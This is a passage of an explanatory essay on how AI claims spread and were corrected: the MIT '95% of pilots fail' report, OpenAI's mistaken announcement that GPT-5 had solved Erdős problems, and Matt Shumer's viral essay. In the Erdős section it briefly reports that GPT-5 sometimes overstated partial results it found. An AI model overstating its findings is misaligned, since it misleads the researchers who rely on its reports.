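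That doesn't show that anyone distorted the results. Kahn (2025), in *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors*, noted NANDA's possible incentive but saw no sign that it had skewed the survey. In *MIT Report on Generative AI Deployments Criticized for Lack of Evidence* (2025), Kevin Werbach, a professor at the Wharton business school, guessed that the authors were doing their best without fully appreciating academic standards. Werbach had filled in a form on NANDA's website asking for personal information to get the report, but received nothing and eventually found it in someone else's LinkedIn post.

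### How the number spread

Estrada had interviewed Challapally for the article and included the report's advice on what successful companies do. She made another error, though, in writing that internal builds succeed "only one-third as often" as purchased tools. The success rates were 33% and 67%, so internal builds succeed about half as often. A day later, Fortune (2025) presented the opposite side of the report in a separate story about workers who were using chatbots without their employers' approval, but the story about failure became the famous one.

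Other outlets applied the 95% figure to different things. Axios' *MIT study on AI profits rattles tech investors* (2025) applied it to organisations that got zero return. Semafor's *AI fails to bring businesses returns, report says* (2025) applied it to "more than 300 organizations", apparently confusing the 300 public projects with the companies interviewed. In TechSpot's *MIT report says 95% of AI implementations don't increase profits*, Sims wrote instead that almost no AI startups had achieved measurable gains, although Estrada had quoted Challapally praising startups whose revenue had jumped to $20 million in a year.

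Some people who repeated the 95% figure had something to sell. *"AI" skepticism went mainstream this week* (2025), from Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, a podcast that criticises AI hype, cited the figure and then recommended the podcast's own episodes and book. The podcast's makers had been sceptical for years, so there is no reason to think they adopted the view to make sales, but the report gave them a good occasion to advertise.

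The word "failing" probably helped the claim spread a little, but a negative word had too small an effect in the Upworthy headline trials to explain much of the spread. MIT's name must have mattered more. Wiblin admits that he too called it "the MIT study" and pictured a peer-reviewed paper. Werbach suspects that the press and investors liked the number because it seemed so definitive.

### Did it move the stock market?

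On 19 August, the technology-heavy Nasdaq composite index fell 1.5%, according to WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Tuesday, 8/19/2025* (2025). The chipmaker Nvidia lost 3.5% and the software company Palantir 9.4%. Nusca (2025), in *Just don't call it an AI bubble*, suggested that the MIT report "may have started to sink in" but added that the fall might just be a small correction, a doubt that later accounts often left out.

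The report does not explain the timing of the fall in share prices very well. Fortune published its article before the market opened on Monday, so investors had a full day of trading to react before the sharp fall on Tuesday. The broader S&P 500 had been slipping since the previous Friday. Palantir's shares fell for the sixth trading day in a row on Wednesday, according to CNBC (2025), so their slide began on 13 August, five days before the article. CNBC attributed part of that slide to a critical report by Citron Research, a short seller (an investor who profits when a share price falls), and saw no single trigger for the wider drop.

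Investors had other reasons to sell that week:

- Technology shares in the S&P 500 had risen more than 50% since April and cost about 30 times expected earnings, the highest ratio in a year, according to Reuters' *US Tech-Stock Stumble Shows Vulnerability in AI Trade* (2025).
- The chair of the US central bank was due to speak on Friday, and investors feared he would disappoint hopes of lower interest rates.
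- August and September have on average been the worst months for the S&P 500 over the past 35 years.
- OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told reporters the week before that investors were overexcited about AI.

A same-day account, AP News' *Palantir, Nvidia and other AI stars dim as Wall Street falls further* (2025), did not mention the MIT report. By Wednesday a strategist at the bank UBS was calling the report a possible contributor to the fall, according to the Marshall Independent's *Wall Street steadies after Nvidia, Palantir and other AI stars trim their losses* (2025). That article suggested high prices might be the larger factor. Nvidia fell as much as 3.9% that morning and finished the day down 0.1%. The Nasdaq 100, an index of the exchange's largest companies, ended August 0.16% lower, according to Fortune (2025).

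The report may well have added to the selling, since professional investors mentioned it at the time. But how much of the fall it caused is unknown, and similar findings had not drawn such a reaction before. Kahn recalls a 2023 survey by the consultancy Capgemini in which 88% of AI pilots never reached production, and thinks investors in August 2025 were "actively looking for reasons to bail". The supposed effect on the market then gave journalists a reason to write about the 95% figure again, this time as the finding that had frightened Wall Street.

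### The corrections

Good corrections appeared quickly, so anyone who looked could have found the error in August. In a post that same week, Werbach wrote that the report offered no support for the 95% claim, and called on NANDA to release the data or retract. Raynovich, in *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study*, quoted Werbach at length and made the point about the denominator, comparing the headline to a claim that 95% of drivers fail when most of them have no car.

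Comparable audience figures for the headline and the corrections don't seem to exist, but indirect evidence suggests the headline reached more people. Raynovich complained that superficial reposts on LinkedIn had buried Werbach's analysis. In November, *Why your AI projects keep failing* (Walch, 2025) repeated the 95% figure in Fortune itself, and in June 2026 Estrada's article still had its original headline and sample sizes. Wiblin's detailed rebuttal came out in April 2026, eight months after the original story. Wiblin says that "literally tens of millions of people" remember the statistic, but gives no source for that estimate.

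The critics had incentives too. Raynovich's company sells access to a database of successful corporate AI projects, which Raynovich concedes is biased towards success. 80,000 Hours has a reason to dispute that AI is overhyped, since its warnings depend on AI becoming very powerful. The blurb for 80,000 Hours' *'95% of AI Pilots Fail'* (2026) advertises a "hidden agenda" and calls the statistic "100% wrong. And not by accident either". In the episode, Wiblin is gentler, accepting that the authors sincerely believe in what they are building. Wiblin also overcorrects, saying that a quarter of custom AI projects "rapidly turn a profit". The report doesn't show that, because a project could count as a success for improving productivity alone.

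### What is left of the sceptical reading

The best defence of the sceptics is that their main point, that few companies could show a profit from AI in 2025, never depended on the 95% figure. For that question, a share of all organisations is a reasonable measure. A manager deciding whether to run a pilot wants to know how many pilots succeed, but an investor paying for data centres also cares about the 40 organisations in 100 that looked at custom tools and didn't try one, because they are potential customers who weren't convinced.

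A larger survey gives the sceptics some support. In McKinsey's 2025 global survey of 1,993 participants in 105 countries, 61% said AI had no effect on their organisation's overall profit. That is a poor result for such an expensive technology, although 61% is well below 95%. Werbach, who criticised the report, also thought there were good reasons to wonder whether the returns justified the investment.

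The results were also early. Challapally and colleagues warn that six months may be too short to judge complex systems, and Wiblin points out that the pilots used the much weaker models of 2024. A company that had gained nothing by June 2025 might have gained a lot a year later.

The evidence from 2026 is thin and mixed at best. A study by the consultancy Bain found that AI was paying off much less than companies had expected, according to Axios' *The business of AI's 4 harsh realities* (2026), which also reported that chief executives were complaining about the cost. A disappointing return can still be positive, so the finding doesn't confirm the claim of zero returns. The suppliers' accounts don't help much, because Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta do not report separately what they earn from their AI data centres, according to Axios' *We still don't know how, or if, AI makes money*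 (2026). Even if they did, the figures would show what customers spend on AI, not what they gain from it.

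## OpenAI's announcement about the Erdős problems, October 2025

In October 2025, a vice-president at OpenAI announced on X that the company's model GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems that had been open for decades. Mathematicians had already solved them, and GPT-5 had found their papers. OpenAI's staff soon deleted their posts and apologised. Less than three months later, AI did solve an Erdős problem, and by September 2026 it was solving some of the most famous problems in mathematics. The lessons that sceptics drew from the mistake therefore need checking as well as the original claim.

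### What "open" meant

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed thousands of problems in papers and letters and often offered money for a solution, from $10 to thousands of dollars. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician now at the University of Manchester, found it hard to keep track of which had been solved. In early 2023 he began listing the problems on a website, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). By October 2025 the site had 1,103 problems, as Sherwood News reported.

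When Bloom marked a problem "open", he meant that he knew of no published solution. This is a weaker claim than "unsolved", because solutions to Erdős problems are scattered across decades of journals. The mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney spent time on Problem 490 as a graduate student before finding that someone had already solved it in a paper unhelpfully titled "On a problem of P. Erdős". Sawhney tells this story in a chapter co-written with OpenAI's Mark Sellke for *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025). They write that, in practice, "open" means roughly that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a solution and found none.

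### Three versions of one result

On 11 October, Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, joked on X that GPT-5 had solved an Erdős problem "by realizing that it had actually been solved 20 years ago". According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, Sellke then reported a larger result, saying that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open" and made substantial progress on another eleven. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, then wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and that all of them had "been open for decades".

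The claim grew at each step. Bubeck's joke credited an earlier solution, Sellke's "listed as open" allowed for one, and Weil's "previously unsolved" ruled it out. This looks like tailoring, although Weil may have misread Sellke. Bubeck is harder to excuse because, as The Decoder pointed out, he knew what the model had contributed when he too later wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions". Bubeck's post had about 100,000 views on X, according to Marcus in *Erdosgate*.

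Bloom replied that Weil's post was "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had only found papers that Bloom hadn't known about. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wrote "This is embarrassing". Yann LeCun, then at Meta, joked that OpenAI's researchers had been "Hoisted by their own GPTards". Nusca (2025) reported in *Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* that Weil's post disappeared and that OpenAI staff who had amplified it apologised. Bubeck deleted his post the next day, saying that people had misunderstood it. He later explained that he was excited about helping researchers find and connect existing knowledge, not about AI making discoveries alone.

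### What GPT-5 had done

Sawhney and Sellke had given GPT-5 each problem listed as open and told it to search the internet for a solution, or at least partial progress. They mention no invented references, though GPT-5 sometimes overstated partial results. In the final count, it had found solutions to nine problems and to the second half of a tenth.

Some of these solutions were very hard to find:

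- Problem 339 comes from a 100-page paper with roughly 700 citations, any of which might have contained the answer. GPT-5 Pro found the right one at the first attempt, from a screenshot of Bloom's page.
- The paper that settles Problem 515 mentions neither Erdős nor the problem. It proves a more general theorem in different vocabulary, so a search for the problem's own terms would probably have missed it.
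- Christian Pommerenke dealt with Problem 1043 in a brief remark between two theorems, relying on an earlier paper in German, which GPT-5 translated. Erdős and his co-authors had published the problem in 1958 and Pommerenke's remark appeared in 1961. It had been open for about three years, not for decades.

GPT-5 also occasionally did some mathematics. Problem 750 asks for a large set of points in a network with no links between them. GPT-5 found a theorem about a slightly different object, a large part of the network that splits into two such sets, and then obtained the required set by taking the larger of the two. For Problem 848, it suggested a new idea that helped Sawhney and Sellke finish a proof that commenters on Bloom's site had begun.

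This account comes from OpenAI's researchers, but anyone can look up the references, and Bloom accepted them. He called the model's literature searching "already useful and impressive enough" and saw no need to describe it as something else. A search like this saves mathematicians from working for months on a problem that somebody has already solved. But it is not evidence that the model could have solved the ten problems itself, which is what most readers took Weil to mean.

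### Why the correction was quick

Weil's job was to promote GPT-5 to scientists, and hardly any result would have promoted it better than ten solved Erdős problems. Few people besides mathematicians would have been interested in ten rediscovered papers. Weil could have avoided the mistake by asking Sellke one question, but waiting carried a risk because other people were already running similar searches on Bloom's list. Technology companies have "strong incentives" to overstate what their products can do and to announce breakthroughs too early, because they are under constant pressure to outpace competitors, according to a UC San Diego article about the Leiden Declaration. Mathematicians published the declaration, a statement on AI, in June 2026.

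Objections to Weil's claim came within hours, whereas Fortune's headline about failing AI pilots was still uncorrected ten months after publication. Weil's claim depended on the meaning of one word on one public website. Bloom, who had chosen that word, was on X and willing to reply, and anyone who doubted him could check the papers. Rivals also had a reason to spread the correction. Hassabis competes with OpenAI for customers and researchers, and his three-word reply reached far more people than a technical explanation would have. His interest doesn't make him wrong, and Google DeepMind was soon testing its own models on the same list.

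The correction was then exaggerated too. Olson (2025) wrote in a Bloomberg column, *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, that GPT-5 had "simply scraped answers off the internet and regurgitated them as its own". In fact, GPT-5 had supplied references to other people's papers, and OpenAI's staff had made the answers sound like the model's own.

### The problems that AI did solve

Two young enthusiasts soon repeated OpenAI's mistake. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate working with his friend Liam Price, posted a proof of Problem 333. He believed it was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved entirely on its own. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős himself had settled the question in 1977. Barreto admitted the error, said it was the second time this had happened to him, and asked everyone on the site to search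 the literature more carefully.

On 4 January 2026, Barreto announced a solution to Problem 728, about when certain numbers divide others. GPT-5.2 Pro produced the argument, and Aristotle, a system made by the startup Harmonic, turned it into a formal proof, which a computer can check line by line. KoishiChan, a forum member who had often found older solutions to problems that AI was credited with solving, searched for an earlier solution to this one and found none. According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), that made the solution the first recognised case of AI solving an Erdős problem autonomously.

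The literature search mattered because a formal proof shows that a result is correct, not that it is new. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) recounts that Problem 397, another early success for AI, turned out to be a question from China's 2012 selection test for its national olympiad team. A model may also repeat a known proof without attribution. Bubeck and colleagues describe two computer scientists who were delighted when GPT-5 proved a result they had wondered about for years, until they learned that the mathematician Noga Alon had published the same proof almost three years earlier.

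In January 2026, Google DeepMind reported on 700 of Bloom's open problems and separated new solutions from existing ones. Its system solved four problems and found existing solutions to nine more. (A later survey, *From Solvers to Research* (2026), gives these figures as five and eight.) A headline crediting AI with solving 13 open problems would have been misleading, because about two thirds of them were already solved. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that the researchers thought many of the problems were open because the literature was obscure, not because they were hard. In May, a second DeepMind team reported solving 9 of 353 problems, for a few hundred dollars per problem.

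Much more important results followed. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI disproved Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. On 1 August it released computer-checked proofs of results on ten more open problems, three of them posed by Erdős. According to Live Science's *'Predatory behavior'*, OpenAI announced on 8 September that 10,000 AI agents had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a $1 million prize.

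Despite these successes, AI models solved few of the Erdős problems in a test by the research group Epoch AI. Bloom chose the 68 problems, all of which he considered both important and difficult. With a budget of $300 per problem, an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two and four other models solved none, according to *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). That is roughly $10,000 per solution, which is cheap for a result worth publishing in a leading journal. But someone who heard only the announcements would probably guess a success rate far above 3%.

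### Did the false alarm matter later?

No survey seems to have measured whether the October post made people doubt OpenAI's later announcements, but mathematicians readily believed the unit distance result. OpenAI published it with a companion paper in which nine leading mathematicians discussed whether the proof was correct and why it mattered. One of them, Tim Gowers, said he would have recommended it to a top journal "without any hesitation". The embarrassment in October may have encouraged OpenAI to be this careful, although a result that important would have needed outside checking anyway.

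OpenAI's credibility did suffer in September 2026, in a dispute over credit. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, had been making progress on Navier-Stokes using OpenAI's programming tool, Codex. Buckmaster suspected that OpenAI's system had benefited from their work, though he conceded he had no proof. OpenAI said his prompts could not have influenced it. Buckmaster also said that Bubeck had offered him first authorship of OpenAI's paper if he left Alpöge off. Bubeck denied threatening him and said the offers were meant to help. These accounts appear in *25位菲尔兹奖得主联名愤怒，OpenAI退出赞助*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻.

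The sceptics of October 2025 were right about the post but often wrong about what it implied. Marcus compared it to OpenAI's 2019 claim that a robot had "solved" the Rubik's cube and argued that people should have checked such an extraordinary claim before believing it. That advice was sound, as Barreto's false alarm two months later showed. Olson treated the blunder as the latest sign that OpenAI's path to superintelligent machines was "looking ever fuzzier". That inference held up poorly, because people can learn a lot about how a company communicates from an executive's careless post, but very little about what its next model will be able to do.

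Experts with no wish to belittle AI also made assessments that soon became outdated. In November 2025, Gowers wrote in Bubeck and colleagues' report that language models were not yet likely to have the main idea for solving a difficult problem. This fairly described the models he had used, but it was out of date six months later. Later progress doesn't vindicate Weil, because his claim was about what GPT-5 had already done.

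### The Fields medallists' objection

By the autumn of 2026, mathematicians' main complaint about AI companies had shifted from false results to how the companies pursued and announced correct ones. On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published a declaration, which Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can solve major open problems but argue that the companies' push to do so "as a benchmark" harms the subject. A famous problem used to be a good goal because solving it nearly always required a new idea, which other mathematicians then studied, simplified and taught. If a company takes the answer and moves on, that goal is gone and perhaps nobody understands more than before. The medallists also complain that companies rush to announce solutions without properly explaining the methods or citing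 earlier work.

In *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*, Howlett connects companies' choice of famous problems to publicity, describing a race to solve the highest-profile ones to demonstrate their models. The signatories don't quite say this themselves. One of them, Terence Tao, had appeared in an OpenAI promotional video a few months earlier and now has mixed feelings about it. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), he warns that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can set off a huge AI effort to solve it first, so mathematicians may stop sharing promising ideas.

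The desire for publicity explains the choice of Navier-Stokes better than it explains the choice of the Erdős problems. Companies also used Bloom's list because it was a convenient test, with hundreds of problems of varying difficulty in one place, mostly in areas of mathematics that suit language models. Until May 2026, most of the new solutions came, to Bloom's surprise, from hobbyists and students who used public models and had none of their own to sell, though they may have wanted recognition.

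Dan Roberts, who leads research at OpenAI, gave the company's conciliatory reply. He acknowledged that rapid progress would be disruptive and said OpenAI wanted more exchange with mathematicians, but this does not answer the charge about publicity. Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, was blunter. He agreed that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but predicted that the medallists' objections "will not age well", according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). Mathematicians already rely on proofs too long for any one person to absorb, and Nguyen expects them to learn to interpret AI proofs in the same way.

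Gowers, who also has a Fields Medal, declined to sign the letter. He explained in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (Gowers, 2026) that many mathematicians, including him, care mainly about solving problems and see understanding as a means to that end. He disclosed that OpenAI gives him free access to its models but has never paid him.

In October 2026, OpenAI pledged $5 million to a mathematics foundation. The Association for Human Mathematics, which concerned mathematicians had launched the month before, responded critically. Euronews' *After AI maths backlash, OpenAI pledges $5m to math foundation* (2026) quotes the association as saying, "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done."

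## Matt Shumer's essay "Something Big Is Happening", February 2026

The disputes over Apple's puzzles, the 95% figure and the Erdős problems each began with a specific result that outsiders could check. Matt Shumer, who runs an AI company, posted "Something Big Is Happening" on X on Tuesday 10 February 2026. His essay was harder to check because much of it was a prediction about readers' jobs. It also reached a far bigger audience, with 80 million views by Friday, according to X.

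### What Shumer claimed

In *Something big is happening in AI*, the shortened version of the essay that Fortune published, Shumer (2026) asks readers to recall February 2020, when a few people were worried about a virus overseas and most others thought they were overreacting. About three weeks later, everyone's life had changed. Shumer thinks AI is in the same "this seems overblown" phase, and that what follows will be much bigger than Covid.

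Shumer's main evidence is his own experience at work. "I am no longer needed for the actual technical work of my job," he writes. He says he describes an app in plain English, leaves his computer for four hours and comes back to a finished product. In that time, the model writes tens of thousands of lines of code, opens the app, clicks through it and fixes the faults. He says the result is "usually perfect" when he tests it.

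According to a section-by-section summary by SeanZoR (2026) in *Something Big Is Happening*, the longer original also cites measurements by METR. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. Shumer wrote that this had been about ten minutes a year earlier, then an hour, and nearly five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. He said it was doubling about every seven months, possibly as fast as every four. If the trend continued, he wrote, AI would work alone for days within a year, for weeks within two and on month-long projects within three.

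Ten minutes is wrong, since METR's figure was already about an hour in March 2025. It also doesn't fit the rest of the passage, because going from ten minutes to five hours between February and November 2025 would require a doubling roughly every two months.

Shumer argues that AI affected programmers first because AI companies concentrated on coding, and that law, finance, medicine and other work done on a screen will follow. He cites a prediction by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI will eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years. Shumer adds that the capability for "massive disruption" could arrive by the end of 2026, though the economic effects would take longer. He argues that people who lost work to earlier machines could retrain, but that AI is also improving at "whatever you retrain for".

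Shumer spends the rest of the essay advising readers to pay $20 a month for Claude or ChatGPT, pick the strongest model in the settings and spend an hour a day trying it on real work. He also tells them to build up savings and be careful about new debt. The advice to practice with AI is in tension with his prediction, because if AI soon does everything that people do on a screen, knowing how to use it gives only a short head start. Shumer more or less accepts this, calling it a brief window and saying the advantage disappears once everyone has caught up.

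### What he had to gain

Shumer, 26, was chief executive of OthersideAI, which makes the AI writing assistant HyperWrite. He also had a small venture capital fund, according to Business Insider's *Gary Marcus calls out viral AI essay as alarmist 'hype'* (2026). TBPN Digest's *Matt Shumer on his 50M-view AI essay* (2026) summarises an interview in which he discussed his investments in the chip company Etched and in AgentRelay and AgentMail, which build connections between AI systems. These companies stand to gain if more people use AI. Shumer discloses at the start of the essay that he builds and invests in AI, but Fortune's version doesn't name the investments.

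Mediaite's *Glorified Ad or Grave Warning?* quotes a journalist who mocked Shumer for telling people to "pay for AI tools like his". But Shumer recommended Claude and ChatGPT, which are products of much larger companies. He promoted himself more directly by suggesting that readers follow him on X to find out which model is best, and he ended by asking them to share the essay with someone they care about.

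### From X to Fortune and television

Mediaite reported 33 million views early on. Briefly's *Author of viral 'Something Big is Coming' essay says AI helped him* put the count above 60 million by Wednesday evening, and QOSHE's *Guy Who Wrote Viral AI Post Wasn't Trying to Scare You* (2026), a copy of a New York magazine interview, put it at 73 million on Thursday morning. It passed 80 million by Friday morning and later reached 82 million, according to AI with Alec's *AIWA "The One Thing" #06*. Nearly all the views therefore came in the first three days.

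All of these numbers come from X and count displays, but some publications treated them as counts of people or downloads. Fortune said in a photo caption that "more than 50 million people" had viewed the essay. SmarterX's *An AI Insider's Warning Reached 72+ Million* equated the views with more than a third of X's users. Lanos's podcast page, *Something Big Is Happening*, said that people had downloaded the essay 80 million times.

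Fortune published its version of Shumer's essay on Wednesday morning, a day after he posted it on X. By the end of the week he had also talked to TBPN, New York magazine and CNBC's *Power Lunch*. Fortune ran a rebuttal by its AI editor on Thursday and another by two outside writers the following week, so the post led to at least three Fortune articles.

Fortune said it had adapted the essay for brevity, but the adaptation also softened the boldest forecast. In the original on X, Shumer reports that AI developers expect other professions to be affected within one to five years, with some saying less, and adds, "I think 'less' is more likely." Fortune changed this to "I see more disruption, and soon," which is harder to prove wrong.

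### Was X paying for long articles?

On 7 January, a few weeks before Shumer's essay, X opened its Articles feature to all paying subscribers, according to PPC Land's *X doubles creator revenue pool and offers 1m for top article*. Ten days later it offered $1 million for the best-performing article, according to Communicate's *X revamps creator payouts, announces $1 million reward for top article* (2026). According to Social Media Today, entrants had to be paying subscribers in the United States, the article had to be original and at least 1,000 words long, and X would judge it mainly by how often verified users saw it in the main feed.

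That contest closed on 30 January, eleven days before Shumer's post. X's next cash promotion was for video advertisements around the Super Bowl, according to *X pays $1 million prize to creator with history of racist posts* (2026). Shumer may have earned money from ordinary revenue sharing if he was enrolled, but neither he nor X seems to have published a figure.

X's push for long articles may still have helped him. In early January, an article by the self-improvement writer Dan Koe had reached 170 million views, more than twice Shumer's total, according to MEXC. The article that won the contest had more than 44 million. By comparison, Shumer's 80 million was a very good result for an essay about AI but not an outlier, and the format's popularity on X that winter probably accounted for some of it.

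### Why this form travelled

Shumer says he wrote the essay for his parents after trying to explain the new models to them over the Super Bowl weekend. His father is a lawyer a few years from retirement. Shumer had looked for something to show them but found only articles "written for nerds by nerds". In *Love It If We Made It*, Siegler thought the essay was good mainly because it was "digestible", unlike a recent essay by Amodei. In *AI Industry's Big Flaw*, under the headline "No One Speaks Normie", Brown made the same complaint about the whole industry.

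Writing the essay as a letter to family also makes it sound less like marketing. Shumer writes that he had been giving friends "the polite, cocktail-party version" and now owed them the honest one. The newsletter writer Nahman, in *The "world" according to AI pushers*, calls this a whistle-blower's tone and recalls reading the essay in bed with a tightening chest. Nahman learned only after reading it that critics had previously accused Shumer of exaggerating.

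Fear alone is a poor explanation for the essay's spread, since words for fear slightly lowered clicks in the Upworthy trials. Shumer also gave frightened readers something cheap to do that evening, and the early numbers fit the idea that people valued this advice. At 39.7 million views, the essay had 60,571 likes and 106,860 bookmarks, which users add to find a post again. People don't usually bookmark something just because it scared them, though this evidence is only suggestive without comparable figures for similar essays.

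The essay also came out at a good time. Investors were selling software shares that month, partly because Anthropic had released tools for legal and other office work, and many people were trying coding agents for the first time. Olson (2026) argues in *The AI panic ignores something important* that the sell-off made the public more receptive to a dramatic story. Shumer told readers that investors already agreed with him.

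### The criticisms and Shumer's replies

Olson mainly objected that the essay is "more testimony than evidence". She wrote that none of its 4,783 words point to data showing that AI will soon put millions of professionals out of work. The METR figures are data, but they measure what models can do in tests. Most of the case for job losses rests on anecdotes and on forecasts by people who sell AI.

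Marcus, in *About that Matt Shumer post that has nearly 50 million views*, called Shumer's essay "weaponized hype". He pointed out that Shumer didn't mention METR's 50% success threshold or its focus on coding instead of work in general. Kumar, in *Something Big Is Being Sold*, checked the essay claim by claim and found hardly any lies, but thought it made true statements misleading by removing their context.

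Marcus and Olson also cited a METR experiment in which experienced programmers took 19% longer when they used AI tools. The result was weaker evidence against Shumer than it sounded, because METR had published it in 2025 and he was writing about models released the week before his essay. Marcus conceded that something had changed recently. Willison's *15 posts tagged "november-2025-inflection"* also describes a very noticeable jump in the usefulness of coding agents, but dates it to November.

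The most important objection came from Kahn (2026), in *Matt Shumer's viral blog about AI's looming impact on knowledge workers*. Kahn expects AI to transform office work by 2029 and so agreed with the essay's general direction, but argued that coding is unusual because software can be tested automatically. Bad code fails to run, and developers can train a model on thousands of such failures without asking a person. There is no equivalent test for a contract or a treatment plan.

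Kahn supported this with GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, in which human experts agreed with one another about the quality of AI output only 71% of the time. OpenAI's automatic grader matched the experts' judgments 66% of the time, and Kahn concluded that such a check might be wrong in a third of cases. That goes too far, because the experts disagreed with one another almost as often, and the grader's disagreements with them may just be differences of taste. But if experts can't agree on what good work is, it is harder to train a model to produce it.

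Shumer's critics included AI optimists as well as sceptics who thought he oversold AI. Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI, but that's the only thing*, accepted that AI completes complex tasks at record speed but called the essay irresponsible, arguing that comparing AI with a pandemic frightens people and encourages legislators to restrict it. Both work with the Abundance Institute, and they used the article to promote a "right to compute" and tax credits for AI training.

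Shumer replied that he had not meant to scare anyone and wanted people to start using the tools. He would have framed some parts differently if he had expected so much attention, according to Tuser Parabola's *Investor Matt Shumer Clarifies Viral Essay Wasn't Meant to Alarm Readers* (2026). By his account, expecting a bigger audience would have made him more careful, which is the opposite of the usual worry about attention.

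Shumer sounded more careful in interviews. He told TBPN that AI would not argue cases in court for years and that partners in law firms might thrive while junior lawyers struggled. He told New York magazine that AI might not affect people within a year, and he told Business Insider that people deserved a warning "even if there is a 20% chance of this happening". In the essay, by contrast, he wrote, "we're not making predictions." This difference can be a sign of tailoring claims to each audience, but the interviews came after the criticism, so he may have retreated to a position that was easier to defend.

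Other readers dismissed the essay because AI had helped write it, which Shumer openly acknowledged. He gave Claude articles he admired, told it where he disagreed, and had it interview him for more than an hour. After writing a draft, he used Claude again for criticism and wording. If the result got millions of views, he said, "it's clearly good enough". The columnist Megan McArdle argued that a machine-written essay with this much influence was evidence that AI would be disruptive. The essay's influence is some evidence that AI can help a person write persuasively, but it has no bearing on whether lawyers will lose their jobs. Marcus also noticed that Shumer had thanked three people for reviewing the drafts.

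In 2024, Shumer announced an AI model, Reflection 70B, as the world's "top open-source model", but other people could not reproduce the results he advertised. The Guardian, quoted in Wikipedia's *Something Big Is Happening*, wrote of that claim, "which it was not". Marcus writes that many people saw a fraud, although a failure to reproduce results doesn't show that Shumer knew they were wrong. This history matters for one claim, that the models' work was "usually perfect", because readers have only Shumer's word for it and he had overrated a model before. Olson considers the history beside the point.

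### How the claims have fared

Shumer's forecast about task length has done well. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR reported in November 2026 that public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours, or more than three working days of skilled human effort, on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Starting from five hours in November 2025, Shumer's two doubling times would give about 16 or 40 hours a year later. METR's result lies between them, though it had changed its tasks in the meantime. METR now puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

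Marcus's caveat about the 50% threshold still applies. Time horizons also measure how long a task would take a person, not whether an AI system can work unattended for days. But his wider suggestion that readers shouldn't take Shumer seriously looks less justified than it did in February, because models now usually match or beat the skilled people who tried METR's coding and optimisation tasks.

Shumer's claim that AI had begun to build the next AI was true in a limited sense. OpenAI had said that its model GPT-5.3-Codex was "instrumental in creating itself". Ars Technica's *With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI pitches Codex for more than just writing code* (2026) explained that this meant debugging, managing deployments and handling test results, tasks for which software companies were already using such tools.

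His rule for other kinds of work has not held up. Shumer wrote that if AI "even kind of works" on a task today, it will almost certainly do it nearly perfectly in six months. Nine months later, Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. Measured against that standard, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. In research tasks, the models tended to stick with their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Epoch AI is one research group with high standards, and work at 82% can be valuable, but this is the kind of screen-based job Shumer had in mind. The results support Kahn's argument that work without automatic tests would take longer.

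Shumer's comparison of AI with Covid fails if it means that everyone's life would change suddenly within weeks. If it means only that AI will eventually matter more than the pandemic did, it is too early to judge. No one seems to have tested his promise that an hour of practice a day would put readers ahead of 99% of the people around them.

Olson reported in February that the Yale Budget Lab had found no discernible disruption to the American labour market since ChatGPT's launch. Official figures show no surge in productivity since then. Output per hour in American businesses outside farming grew 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, which was at the low end of the range of growth over the past two years, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Growth would probably be faster if AI were already replacing office workers on a large scale.

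Another figure fits Shumer's story more easily. The International Business Times reported that pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the same quarter, and that 2026 was on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. Workers' share can fall because machines replace them, but also because profits rise for other reasons, so the figure isn't conclusive evidence for his story. Counted from the date of the essay, the prediction Shumer borrowed from Amodei has until early 2031 to come true.

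## Newsletters that sell doubt and newsletters that sell enthusiasm

Shumer's essay reached millions of people who had never heard of him. But a newsletter writer needs the same readers to come back every week, and needs some of them to like the newsletter enough to pay for it. In December 2024, several newsletter writers argued about whether some of them were selling a comforting opinion about AI.

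Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, started a debate on 5 December with *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*. He divided critics of AI into outside critics, who post on social networks and in newsletters and think that "AI is fake and sucks", and inside critics, who build or study AI and think it is "real and dangerous". Newton agreed with the inside critics.

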